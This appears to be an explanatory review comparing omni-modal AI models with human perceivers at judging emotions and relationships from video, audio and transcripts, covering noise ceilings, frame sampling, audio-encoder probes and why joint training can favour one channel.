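# How AI models compare with people at reading social cues from video, sound and speech

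## What social perception is and what counts as matching it

Social perception is judging people's emotions, intentions, relationships and roles from how they look, sound and speak. Psychologists treat it as one part of a wider ability, social intelligence. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) traces that idea to Edward Thorndike, who in 1920 described it as understanding people and acting wisely towards them. Computer scientists took up the perceptual part first, with separate programs that sorted faces, voices or sentences into a few categories. Some current systems are omni-modal models, which are language models that take in video, sound and text together. Researchers can give such a model the same recording and question as a human viewer and compare the answers directly. Few have done so carefully. Liu and colleagues reviewed 176 publications and found that every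 system attempted some form of social perception, but assessments centred on people were rare.

### Cues and channels

Suppose someone asks a friend how the day went, and the friend says "I'm fine" in a flat voice while looking away. The listener receives evidence through three channels, which research papers call modalities. The words carry a literal claim, and their choice and grammar may hint at how well the two know each other. The sound carries prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pauses of speech, along with sighs and laughter. The picture shows the face, gaze direction, posture and gesture. Some cues come from how the two people interact rather than from either person alone. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that friends laugh over or straight after each other more than strangers do, and that outsiders can hear a sense of connection in how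 quickly two speakers answer each other.

Channels can convey the same information, as when someone says "I'm fine" with a bright voice and a smile. They can also convey different parts of it. When someone says "She's here", a listener can tell from the words that someone has arrived, from the voice that the speaker dreads it, and from the speaker's gaze who has come. The listener needs all three channels to make the whole judgement. Integration means reaching a judgement from several channels jointly. In the scene with the friend, the words conflict with the voice and gaze, which is called a cue conflict. A listener who always believed the words would show channel dominance, which means relying on one channel whatever the others show.

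When the words, sound and video of a clip convey the same social cues, a system that reads only the transcript can score as well as one that also uses the sound and video. A high score on such clips is therefore weak evidence that a system combines the three.

### What people can tell from a short clip

Much of the evidence on human skill comes from research on "thin slices", brief samples of behaviour. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) pooled 38 independent results from studies in which untrained judges saw or heard less than five minutes of a person's behaviour. Their judgements were compared with separately established facts or ratings, such as whether the person was lying or how supervisors rated a therapist. The average correlation was .39 (95% confidence interval .34 to .48), where 0 means no relation and 1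 a perfect one. Judgements based on clips of under half a minute were about as accurate as those based on clips of four or five minutes.

Ambady and Rosenthal translate a correlation of .39 into correct classification "nearly 70% of the time". That percentage describes a hypothetical choice between two options, and most of the studies gave no counts of correct answers. Such counts did exist for lie detection, where a critic they cite put accuracy at rarely more than 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

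The meta-analysis gives only limited evidence on how accuracy depends on the channels judges receive. Judgements from face and body together correlated .54 with the criterion, from the face alone .40, from transcripts .29, from tone of voice .26, and from face, body and speech together .28. None of these differences was statistically significant, and most are between different studies with different tasks. In the three studies that showed some judges the face and body and gave others the speech as well, the correlation was .24 without speech and .42 with it, but this difference was not significant either. Testing whether more channels help people would require showing the same clips in several forms.

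Ambady and Rosenthal use "accuracy" to mean the accuracy of a group's pooled judgement, and the median study had 37 judges. Their later paper, *Half a Minute*, again describes people as accurate "in their consensual judgments of others". The .39 figure therefore describes the pooled answer of many raters and is weak evidence of how well one person does alone.

People can also judge relationships from thin slices of behavior. Girard and colleagues list experiments in which observers distinguished friends from strangers using silent video or brief audio, and one in which listeners could judge the quality of a relationship after the experimenters digitally removed the words.

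### How people combine face and voice

*The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* provides the kind of comparison that the meta-analysis lacks. In its clips, 24 actors speak and sing neutral sentences such as "Kids are talking by the door" with different emotions. When 247 students named the emotion, they chose the one the actor had intended 80% of the time with face and voice, 75% with the face only and 60% with the voice only. In two similar collections, the corresponding figures were 64%, 58% and 41% for CREMA-D, and 73%, 59% and 44% for GEMEP.

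How much it helps to both see and hear a speaker depends on the emotion. In strongly acted speech, recognition of happiness fell from 84% with video and sound to 44% with sound alone, while recognition of anger stayed above 90%. People recognized calm more often from the voice alone (75%) than from the face alone (58%). The recordings included only takes that conveyed the emotion clearly in both face and voice, so these figures probably overstate how well people recognize subtle emotions in everyday conversation.

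Combining senses involves deciding which signals belong together, weighing how reliable each one is, and merging them, as the editorial *Multisensory integration* (2026) describes it. A standard benchmark for the weighing gives each cue an influence in proportion to its precision. If the face suggests a value *f* with variance σ_f², and the voice a value *v* with variance σ_v², the combined estimate is

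*w·f* + (1 − *w*)·*v*, where *w* = (1/σ_f²) / (1/σ_f² + 1/σ_v²).

If the variance is 1 for the face and 4 for the voice, the face gets a weight of 0.8. In a dark room, the face becomes less reliable, so the voice gets more weight.

People do roughly this in some experiments. *Understanding audiovisual affective processing* (Gao, Green and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which viewers of mismatched clips relied on the face until the experimenters degraded the picture, and then relied on the voice. Precision probably doesn't fully explain which channel people rely on, though. In six preregistered experiments cited in the review, judgements followed the face when one channel was angry and the other happy, and the voice when one was angry and the other sad. Happiness paired with sadness produced mixed readings, including blends. When people rated videos set to music, the picture had more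 influence on how pleasant they felt, and the sound had more influence on how aroused they felt. People also have trouble ignoring a channel, and a face still affects how they judge a voice when they are told to disregard the face.

Brain research indicates that seen and heard emotion are combined mainly in the posterior superior temporal cortex, towards the back of the upper temporal lobe. According to Gao and colleagues, the two begin to interact early. In one experiment, a change of facial expression while the voice stayed the same produced a response after about 170 milliseconds. Other effects come later, when the brain seems to be evaluating what it has received. This suggests that people don't just judge the face and voice separately and then choose between the two judgements.

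Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain also represents an emotion in a format shared across the senses. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Merges Sights and Sounds to Read Feelings* (2026) reports a brain-imaging study led by Olivier Collignon and Stefania Mattioni. The study found that several face-selective regions carried information about emotions in voices, and that voice-selective regions carried information about emotions in faces. It also found that some regions represented an emotion similarly whether people saw or heard it. An earlier imaging study, *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions*, found no clear sign of regions with a shared format. Its participants were attending to something else while the emotional faces, voices and bodies were presented, which may explain part of the difference.

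### Fact, consensus and the single rater

A model's answer about the friend who says "I'm fine" could count as right because it matches how the friend feels, because it matches what most viewers of the scene would say, or because the model agrees with viewers about as often as one ordinary viewer does. A model can meet one of these standards without meeting the others, and published comparisons do not always use the same one.

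Facts are the clearest standard for judging social perception, but they are rarely available. Ambady and Rosenthal observed that most criteria in this field are somebody's judgement. They excluded people's reports about themselves, which depend on self-knowledge and awareness of how one appears to others. A factual standard is especially hard to find for emotion, since researchers dispute whether expressions reliably reveal it. *RAVDESS* scores viewers against what the actor meant to express, which is a fact about the performance rather than about what the actor felt. Girard and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking whether two people on film had met before, a question with a definite answer that doesn't depend on viewers' judgements.

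Researchers can find a consensus on any question, but whether a model matches it can depend on whom they recruit. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) gives an example from outside social perception, in which a language model graded written summaries. Its grades correlated between .43 and .61 with those of an expert panel, but only between .03 and .07 with those of a crowd panel. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since one crowdworker's grades predicted the others' at above .6. A panel of three experts predicted the crowd's grades as badly as the model did.

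### The noise ceiling

An invented example shows the gap between one rater and many. Five viewers watch five clips of people saying "I'm fine" and say whether each speaker is upset.

| Clip | Truth | Viewers answering "upset" | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | upset | 5 of 5 | upset |
| B | upset | 4 of 5 | upset |
| C | upset | 3 of 5 | upset |
| D | not upset | 1 of 5 | not upset |
| E | upset | 2 of 5 | not upset |

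Compared with the truth, the viewers give 18 right answers out of 25, so the average viewer scores 72%. The majority answer is right on four of the five clips, or 80%. Taking the majority answer removes mistakes that viewers make separately (clips B, C and D), but not a mistake that most of them share (clip E).

A model scored against the viewers' 25 individual answers can do no better than give the majority answer every time, which would still disagree with six of them and score 76%. This limit is the noise ceiling, the best score a predictor could reach given how much human raters disagree with one another. A score of 76% is therefore perfect on these clips, though it would be mediocre on clips about which everyone agreed. *SpeechCritic* (2026), a study of automatic judges of speech, makes the same point about scores near 70%, and reports how often one randomly drawn rater matches the panel's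 majority. That figure slightly overstates the rater's agreement with the panel, because the rater's own vote counts toward the majority. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) deals with this problem by calculating the ceiling twice, once with each participant's own answers in the average and once without them.

For ratings on a scale the arithmetic runs through correlations. Let ρ be the expected correlation between two single raters. The mean of *n* raters then has a reliability of

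*R* = *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

and a model that knew the true value of every clip would correlate with that mean at √*R*, the ceiling that *SCRIBE* (2026) uses. The *RAVDESS* raters also scored how intense each emotion was. For speech, ρ was .22 and the reliability of ten raters .74, which puts the ceiling at about .86. One further rater, compared with the mean of those ten, should reach only √(.22 × .74), or about .40. A model at .60 would then outdo a typical person and still fall well short of the ceiling. For how genuine the emotion seemed, the raters agreed so little (.07 singly, .42 for ten) that the ceiling drops to about .65 and the typical rater to .17.

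The ceiling also rises with the size of the panel. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe people find street scenes, the best attainable correlation rises from .37 with one rating per image to .78 with ten and .87 with twenty. Raw correlations are therefore hard to compare between benchmarks with panels of different sizes. It helps when researchers report both reference lines, one for a typical rater against the consensus of the others and one for an ideal model free of rater noise, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) does.

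Some of this disagreement looks like stable differences in how individuals see others, rather than noise. When a separate group of *RAVDESS* raters judged the same clips twice, their two ratings correlated at .46 for intensity in speech and .42 for genuineness, far above the agreement between different people. The ceiling treats these stable differences as error, and a model that predicts only the average can't capture them.

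### The same score by a different route

A program that answered "upset" to every clip in the table would be right 80% of the time, the same as the majority, without using any evidence from the clips. Such a program has a response bias, a tendency to give one answer more often regardless of the evidence. It scores well here because "upset" is the correct answer for most of the clips.

Balanced sets of clips make this harder but don't rule it out. Girard and colleagues used 20-second clips, with picture and sound, of 96 pairs of people, half of them already acquainted. The average single rater was right about whether a pair was acquainted 60.9% of the time, the crowd 71.9% and the best model 66.7%. With so few pairs, the gap between the model and the crowd was too small to be statistically reliable. But Girard and colleagues write that "equal accuracy is not human-like perception". The model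 recognised 91.7% of the strangers and only 41.7% of the acquainted pairs, while the crowd recognised 74.5% and 70.2%.

Comparing errors can reveal differences that a total score does not show. *RAVDESS* raters mistook calm for happiness in 19% of their answers and sadness for neutral or calm in 17%. A model that reached the same 80% overall but confused anger with happiness would match people's score but not their pattern of errors. Even shared errors are only indirect evidence that a model uses the same cues as people, because it can misjudge the same clip for a different reason. Removing a channel, or giving two channels contradictory content, tests the use of cues more directly. If people's answers shift and the model's do not, the two were relying on different evidence, whatever their scores.

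## How models take in pictures, sound and words

In an omni-modal model, software first selects still frames from a recording, measures the sound and turns both into lists of numbers called vectors. A language model then works from the vectors, not the recording itself, so a cue lost in these steps cannot affect the answer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describe two well-documented examples from the Chinese company Alibaba.

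### From a clip to an answer

Suppose a model is given a ten-second clip of the friend who says "I'm fine", with the question "Is this person upset?" A typical video has 25 or 30 frames per second, so the clip contains at least 250 frames, but the model receives only a few of them. Google's documentation says its Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, or ten frames for this clip. MaxText, an open-source library for training and running language models, defaults to two per second for Qwen3-Omni, or twenty frames. It also sets a maximum of 768 frames, so videos longer than about six and a half minutes get fewer than two per second.

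A picture encoder cuts each video frame into small patches and produces vectors that describe them. Developers usually train this encoder before training the full model. Qwen3-Omni's encoder has about 540 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and began as SigLIP 2, a model that learned largely by matching pictures with captions.

The software processes the clip's soundtrack separately, starting with a list of 160,000 numbers, at 16,000 measurements per second. Every 10 milliseconds, it calculates how much energy a short window of sound contains in each of 128 frequency bands. The result is a spectrogram with about 1,000 columns, which an audio encoder compresses further. Qwen2.5-Omni produces one vector for every 40 milliseconds, or 250 for the clip, and Qwen3-Omni produces one for every 80 milliseconds, or 125. The newer models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026)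 and *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) produce one for every 160 milliseconds, or about 62.

The language model was built to process tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. Vectors from the encoders don't fit this format. As Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, explain, most audio-visual models solve the problem with adapters, small trained networks that convert each picture or sound vector into one that the language model can process like a word. The input then becomes a single sequence,

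*E* = [*E*_V, *E*_A, *E*_T],

where *E*_V holds the picture vectors, *E*_A the sound vectors and *E*_T the words of the question.

Developers usually mix the picture and sound vectors in time order. Qwen2.5-Omni divides a video into two-second chunks and places each chunk's pictures before its sound. Qwen3-Omni drops the fixed chunks and labels every vector with a time code that advances once every 80 milliseconds, so a face and a sound that occur together get matching codes. Qwen Team reports that in long videos these codes became too sparse for the model to learn from well. Qwen3.5-Omni therefore also receives the time as text, in seconds, before each group of frames and at random points in the sound.

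The language model passes the sequence through many layers. In each layer, every position collects information from earlier positions, using weights that the model calculates from the vectors themselves. This operation is called attention. At the last position, the model has a vector *h*, from which it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and then a probability:

*z* = *W h* + *b*, and *p*_k = e^(*z*_k) / Σ_j e^(*z*_j).

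If "Yes" scores 2, "No" scores 1 and every other token scores far lower, the probability of "Yes" is about 73%. The model adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Whether the sound affects the answer at all depends on the weights the model learned in training, because these formulas don't guarantee it.

### What falls between the frames

Some facial expressions last less than a second. If a model samples *r* frames per second at regular intervals, and an expression lasting *d* seconds can begin at any moment, the chance that at least one frame catches it is *r* × *d*, up to 100%. An expression lasting 0.4 seconds has a 40% chance of being caught at one frame per second and an 80% chance at two. Showing how the expression changes takes at least two frames of it, which requires a much higher rate.

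| Frames per second | Chance of at least one frame of a 0.4-second expression | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

A two-second smile appears at either default rate, so the loss mainly affects brief expressions, glances and nods. Nods are a particular problem because a single frame of one may look like a lowered head. Google warns developers that its default rate may miss details in rapid motion, and lets them set a different rate.

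Conversation is also fast compared with these rates. Linguists commonly put the typical gap between speakers' turns at around 0.2 seconds. At one frame per second, only one such gap in five contains a frame, and the frames are too far apart to show whether a reply came after 0.1 seconds or 0.7. A model therefore has to get the speed of replies, one of the cues to friendship, from the sound. A gap of 0.2 seconds covers five of Qwen2.5-Omni's audio vectors, two and a half of Qwen3-Omni's and little more than one of Qwen3.5-Omni's. Having each vector cover more time doesn't necessarily erase the timing, because a single Qwen3.5-Omni vector could still record when speech began within its 160 milliseconds.

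Models can also lose detail in small faces. Gemini represents each frame with 66 tokens at low resolution and 258 at the higher setting. If the tokens cover the picture evenly, a face that fills 3% of a group scene gets about two tokens at low resolution and eight at the higher setting. Gemini also processes sound as a single channel, which removes the differences between left and right that help listeners locate a voice. Qwen3.8-Omni has a second audio encoder that preserves cues to a sound's direction, distance and motion in multichannel recordings, but it can't restore them to a recording made with one microphone.

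A newer option in some Gemini models lets the model search a video instead of sampling it at a fixed frame rate. The model can load a transcript, frames or sound as needed, and can view part of the video at a higher frame rate. Google reports that this uses up to 88% fewer tokens for long videos and improves quality by about 7%. It could help with questions about a particular moment, such as how someone reacted to a remark. But a model that searches the transcript first may not inspect a passage whose words are unremarkable, such as "I'm fine". Google still recommends the fixed rate for clips that need precision at every frame.

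### A transcript in place of the sound

Many tests of social perception have used models that cannot take in sound, so researchers supply video frames and a written transcript instead. In *Social Caption* (Mathur, Thumu and colleagues, 2026), the models received one frame per second and, in half of the runs, a timestamped transcript from the speech-recognition program WhisperX. The researchers left out the sound because most of the open models they were comparing did not support it.

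A transcript preserves some evidence about delivery. Its punctuation can mark a question, and precise timestamps can reveal a long pause. It usually omits pitch, loudness and voice quality. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, expresses the loss in terms of information theory. If *A* is the sound, *T* the transcript made from it and *Y* the correct answer, the loss is

Δ*I* = *I*(*A*; *Y*) − *I*(*T*; *Y*),

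where *I* measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Because the transcript comes from the sound, it can't contain more information about the answer than the sound does, so Δ*I* is never negative. For the topic of a news story it is close to zero. Suppose instead that people who say "I'm fine" are upset half of the time, and that their voices always reveal it. The transcript then gives zero bits of information about whether they are upset and the sound gives one bit, which is everything there is to know.

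Direct access to sound only helps if the model uses it. Billa compared four models that take in speech directly against "cascades", in which OpenAI's speech-recognition model, Whisper, transcribes the speech and a language model reads the transcript. In one test, the systems chose which of seven emotions was expressed in lines from the television series *Friends*. In another, they judged whether clips from television shows were sarcastic.

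| System | Emotion, % correct | Sarcasm, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best cascade (transcript only) | 51.8 | 60.0 |
| Ultravox | 39.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.2 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.9 | 68.1 |

The three open models did worse than the cascade on emotion, even though they received the sound and the cascade did not. On sarcasm, Phi-4 scored one point higher than the cascade and the other two scored lower. Gemini had a clear advantage over the cascade on sarcasm but none on emotion. However, the systems use different language models as well as different inputs, and either could affect the scores. Gemini, for example, might be better at recognising sarcasm from the words alone.

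To separate the two, Billa also paired Whisper with the same language model that each open system contains, and measured agreement between the two versions' answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. For Ultravox, kappa was 0.93 on news topics, where tone hardly matters, but only 0.52 on emotion and 0.55 on sarcasm. When both versions got an emotion wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 68% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. Ultravox thus behaved much like a system that reads transcripts, even on tasks that depend on the voice. Qwen2-Audio's kappa with its transcript-reading counterpart was only 0.05 on sarcasm, but its accuracy was barely above guessing, so whatever else it used did not help.

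All four models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models perform, but researchers can make the same comparison with newer ones.

### What a transcription encoder keeps of the voice

Such results may arise because the audio encoder discards the tone of voice. The correct transcript of "I'm fine" is the same whether the voice is bright or flat, so training for transcription does little to make an encoder distinguish the two. To check, researchers run many recordings through the encoder and train a simple program, called a probe, to predict some property of the voice from the resulting vectors alone. If the probe predicts well on recordings it wasn't trained on, the encoder has preserved that property.

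Whisper was built to transcribe speech, but it also preserves information about how the words are spoken. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), a probe distinguished seven speaking styles with about 51% accuracy at the encoder's first layer and 83% at its last, where guessing would give 14.3%. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports 97.0% accuracy in identifying speakers' accents at layer 22 of 32. Billa's probes recovered almost all of the variation in loudness from Whisper's last layer (an *R*² of .96, where 1 is perfect prediction). They recovered less of the variation in pitch, with an *R*² of .67 at the last layer, down from .78 in an earlier one.

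*How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) gave a classifier measurements of prosody in addition to the encoder's vectors. The researchers scored the classifier on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and counted only the part of the improvement that depended on correct timing. That part was 0.040 at Whisper's input, but only 0.0035 a few layers later. By then, Whisper's vectors apparently contained either the prosody or other information that was equally useful to the classifier.

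Some information about the voice is lost or becomes hard to recover. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes a modified Whisper whose vectors carry substantially more information about emotion, speaker identity, pitch and loudness than the original's. It also makes slightly fewer transcription errors, so an encoder does not have to discard prosody to transcribe accurately. *Heard but Not Heeded* found that the original's vectors for different speaking styles are very alike, with similarities between 0.92 and 1.00, which suggests that style makes up a small part of what the encoder passes on. A probe trained to detect style can find it, but a language model has to learn to separate it from much stronger signals about words.

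The signal must also get through the adapter. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) probed the whole audio path of four models and found a strong prosodic signal in the three that use Whisper encoders, including Qwen2.5-Omni. When speakers expressed different emotions in the same words, probes of these three models scored about 0.72. Probes of Phi-4, which has another type of encoder, scored far lower on this test but could still distinguish questions from statements, with a score of 0.79. In Billa's figures, a probe at the point where sound enters the language model could recover pitch with an *R*² of .63 in Qwen2-Audio but only .37 in Ultravox, whose encoder also comes from Whisper. Much of the pitch information may therefore disappear in the adapter.

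The probes make it unlikely that the encoder is the main reason models with Whisper miss an obvious tone of voice. They are less informative about subtle tones, because a probe that can tell seven distinct styles apart may still miss slight irritation. They also don't show what newer encoders preserve. For Qwen3-Omni, Alibaba replaced Whisper with an encoder trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio, 90% of it for transcription and 10% for wider audio understanding. Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder was trained on 40 million hours of audio paired with text that a speech-recognition model had generated. The emphasis on transcription has persisted, while the number of vectors per second has fallen to a quarter of Qwen2.5-Omni's.

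### How developers put the parts together

Developers rarely train an omni-modal model from scratch. The Qwen models start with a finished language model, a picture encoder from a related vision-language model, and an audio encoder trained separately. In the first stage, Qwen Team keeps the language model fixed and trains the adapters, then the encoders, on pictures or sounds paired with text. It no longer trains each encoder and its adapter together at this stage, because the encoder could learn to compensate for the fixed language model's limitations and become worse at perception. In the second stage, it trains all the parts together on a broader mixture of data, and a later stage adds longer recordings.

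Some other developers add sound to a model that can already process pictures. InternOmni, for example, extends the vision-language model InternVL. Selvakumar and colleagues say this makes training more efficient but may pass on a bias towards vision. They found that the audio-visual model they studied behaved much like the vision-language model it was built on.

In either order, the model trains far less on pictures and sound together than on each separately. The published amounts of second-stage training data, in trillions of tokens, show how the balance has changed.

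| Model | Text | Audio | Images | Silent video | Video with sound | Share with both picture and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 0.92 | 1.99 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 12% |

Models may learn little about combining pictures and sounds even from this joint material, because the two usually agree. A video of a barking dog shows the dog, so a model can describe the sound correctly without using the soundtrack. Selvakumar and colleagues found ordinary videos so unsuitable for separating pictures from sounds that they made their own test cases by swapping soundtracks. In videos of people, too, pictures and sounds often carry the same information. A clip in which a friend says "I'm fine" in a miserable voice is more instructive, but such clips are probably a small minority.

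Post-training can also make a model's answers depend less on the speaker's tone of voice. Qwen Team found that Qwen3.5-Omni answered spoken questions worse than the same questions in writing, so they trained it to give its written-question answers to the spoken versions. This should improve fluency and reasoning. But an answer based on the written words cannot reflect how someone said them, so the method also rewards the model for responding to "I'm fine" the same way whatever the tone. The team also trained the model on other audio tasks, which may counteract this effect. The description of Qwen3.8-Omni again lists consistency between input types among the qualities that training rewards.

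### Why joint training can favour one channel

Researchers found that networks trained jointly on several channels often did worse than the best network trained on a single channel, despite having more information. *SiMO* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recounts attempts to explain this. In 2020, Wang and colleagues attributed it mainly to overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Channels overfit at different speeds, so a single training schedule can't suit all of them. The proposed remedy, gradient blending, gives each channel its own training objective and puts more weight on channels that are still learning patterns that generalise.

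Huang and colleagues offered another explanation in 2022, which they called modality competition. In joint training, one channel gets ahead, partly because of the network's random starting values, and the others never develop fully. A small invented example shows how this can happen even when every channel is perfectly informative. Suppose a network must output *y* = 1 for a happy speaker and *y* = −1 for an unhappy one. The picture supplies the answer at full strength, as *y*, and the voice supplies the same answer at half strength, as 0.5*y*. The network multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

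output = *w*_p · *y* + *w*_v · 0.5*y*.

Both weights start at zero. Training raises each weight in proportion to the remaining error and to the strength of its signal, so the voice's weight always grows half as fast as the picture's. Learning stops when the error reaches zero, which happens at *w*_p = 0.8 and *w*_v = 0.4. The picture then contributes 0.8 of the output and the voice 0.2. Trained on the voice alone, the network would have raised *w*_v to 2, but in joint training the picture's contribution helps bring the error to zero while *w*_v is still only 0.4.

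This network makes no mistakes as long as the channels agree. If the picture disappears, the network's output drops from 1 to 0.2. If a happy face accompanies an unhappy voice, the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the network follows the face. The face and voice were equally reliable in training, so weighting them by precision, the standard benchmark for how people combine cues, would have given them equal influence. Training examples with a misleading face and an accurate voice would have kept the error above zero and increased the voice's weight.

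Wen and colleagues argue that competition between channels is largely inevitable in ordinary joint training, because some channels provide the relevant information more directly than others. They worked on self-driving vehicles, where laser scanners measure distances that cameras can only help to infer, and their jointly trained system did worse than one using the laser scanner alone. Their solution is to train each channel separately before combining them. Omni-modal models already do part of this when they start from trained encoders. They also continue to train on sound without pictures, which pushes them to keep learning from sound. Their hearing may therefore not stay undeveloped in the way the theory describes for small networks.

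Qwen Team reports that Qwen3-Omni matches models of the same size that specialise in one type of input, and attributes this to the early mixing of single-channel and combined data. However, one version scored well below its text-only counterpart on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles (76.0 against 90.0), though it did better on a mathematics competition (65.0 against 61.3). Overall, the results suggest that adding a channel need not seriously weaken the others. They don't show how much a model relies on each channel when several are present at once, since a model can be excellent at each channel separately and still fail to use one of them in combination.

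*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. One type of model carried out the instructed task on 97% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task, but on 0% in scenes where the layout of objects had always revealed the task during training. Training a single model on both kinds of scene gave similar results, 98% and 0%. The model had learned to use the instruction only where the layout did not reveal the task. Language was sometimes easier to learn from than the picture. When the researchers added a visual tag that identified the task to every training image, the model did not learn to use it, because the language already fitted the data.

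A second type of robot model followed a changed instruction on 28% of the same trials and completed neither the old task nor the new one on 42%. So how completely a model drops a redundant cue depends on how developers train it. Xie and Alanwar also tested six vision-language models on conflicts between image and text. These models shifted towards the more reliable source, but only 11% to 82% as much as precision weighting would require. Neither experiment involved voices, so the results support the mechanism but do not show how strongly it affects omni-modal models that judge people.

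## Judging social scenes from moving pictures

Even without sound, viewers can judge two people by how they look, move and stand in relation to each other. Two research groups have compared models with people at making such judgements, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) at Johns Hopkins University found in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* that vision models predicted people's judgements of social interactions poorly. Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) in Finland found in *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* that the chat model GPT-4V rated film scenes much as people did.

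### The Johns Hopkins experiment

Garcia and colleagues used 250 silent, three-second clips of two people doing everyday things. At least ten people rated each clip from one to five on eight scales. Three scales covered the layout: how large the scene was, how far apart the people were, and how much they faced each other. The other five covered whether the action was directed at an object, whether the people were acting jointly, whether they were communicating, and how pleasant (valence) and intense (arousal) the scene was. Four other people watched the clips in a brain scanner.

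The team tested 348 image models, eight video models and more than 20 language models. Each image model received seven frames per clip, although a single frame gave almost the same results. Instead of pictures, the language models received one-sentence descriptions written by 150 online participants, with at least five descriptions for each clip.

The researchers did not ask any model for a rating, and most of the models could not have given one. Instead, they trained probes, like those used on audio encoders, to recover the human ratings from a model's features, the numbers that each layer of the network produces when it processes a clip. They first compressed a layer's features to about 4,700 numbers per clip. If *x*_i is that list for clip *i*, and *y*_i is the average human rating, the predicted rating is *w*·*x*_i, a weighted sum of the features. The weights *w* are those that minimise

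Σ_i (*y*_i − *w*·*x*_i)² + α‖*w*‖².

The first term is the error on 200 training clips. The second penalises large weights, and α sets how strongly. Without the penalty, 4,700 weights could reproduce 200 ratings exactly, even if the features had nothing to do with social life. Statisticians call this method ridge regression.

To choose the best layer for each rating, the researchers fitted the formula to three-quarters of the training clips and predicted the ratings for the remaining quarter, repeating this four times. They then used that layer to predict ratings for 50 new clips. A model's score is the correlation between these predictions and the average human ratings, and the noise ceiling is the agreement among the raters.

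A low score could mean that the information is missing from the features, or that extracting it takes a more complicated formula or more than 200 examples. The scores are also imprecise. With 50 test clips, a correlation of .60 has a 95% confidence interval from about .39 to .75, so small differences between individual models could be due to chance.

### Where pictures were enough and where they were not

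The table compares the best language model with the best vision model, judged by average score. The language model was MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, and the vision model was a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

| Rating | MiniLM, from captions | CLIP, from frames | Type of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | .76 | .77 | image |
| Distance between people | .66 | .66 | image |
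| Facing each other | .53 | .78 | image |
| Action directed at an object | .58 | .54 | language |
| Communicating | .64 | .49 | language |
| Acting jointly | .58 | .32 | language |
| Valence | .69 | .72 | language |
| Arousal | .68 | .39 | language |

Many vision models reached the noise ceiling for visual features of the scene. CLIP even predicted valence well, but it fell furthest short on whether people were acting together and how intense the scene was (arousal). When whole classes of model were compared, those using captions had a statistically reliable advantage over those using frames for joint action, valence and arousal, but not for communication. Of the 30 models with the best averages, 28 used captions and none was a video model.

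The image models' architecture and training objective made no noticeable difference. Larger models did only slightly better, with correlations between size and score of .11 to .35, which is some evidence that making the same kinds of model bigger would not have closed the gap.

It makes sense that the captions did well, because the people who wrote them had already interpreted the clips. A person who writes "two friends are arguing over a map" has recognised both the friendship and the argument, and the language model only has to preserve what the sentence says. So the comparison is between software that has to perceive a scene and software that is given a person's interpretation of it. The instructions also asked for the "actions and interactions of the people", and Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that this may have steered the captions towards the ratings. Captions of conversations often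 contained a word such as "talking".

The researchers altered the captions to see which parts mattered. Shuffling the words made no reliable difference except to ratings of scene size and joint action, so the models relied mainly on which words appeared rather than their order. Masking the verbs lowered most scores, but not those for distance or actions directed at objects. Masking the nouns also lowered most scores, but not those for facing or communicating.

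### What the brain recordings add

Garcia and colleagues used the same method to predict activity in the four viewers' brains. The ventral visual pathway is important for recognising objects, faces and places. Neuroscientists have proposed a separate lateral pathway for moving and social scenes. It runs from areas that respond to motion and bodies to the superior temporal sulcus (STS), which also helps to combine seen and heard emotion. The table shows the two models that predicted brain activity best overall, X3D-S and BEiT v2, alongside a set of hand-engineered features from an earlier study of the clips.

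| Brain region | X3D-S (video) | BEiT v2 (image) | Hand-engineered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion area (MT) | .44 | .25 | .39 |
| Body area | .43 | .35 | .37 |
| Object area | .35 | .33 | .34 |
| Posterior STS | .25 | .28 | .26 |
| Anterior STS | .25 | .29 | .29 |
| Face area | .51 | .54 | .42 |
| Place area | .52 | .59 | .44 |

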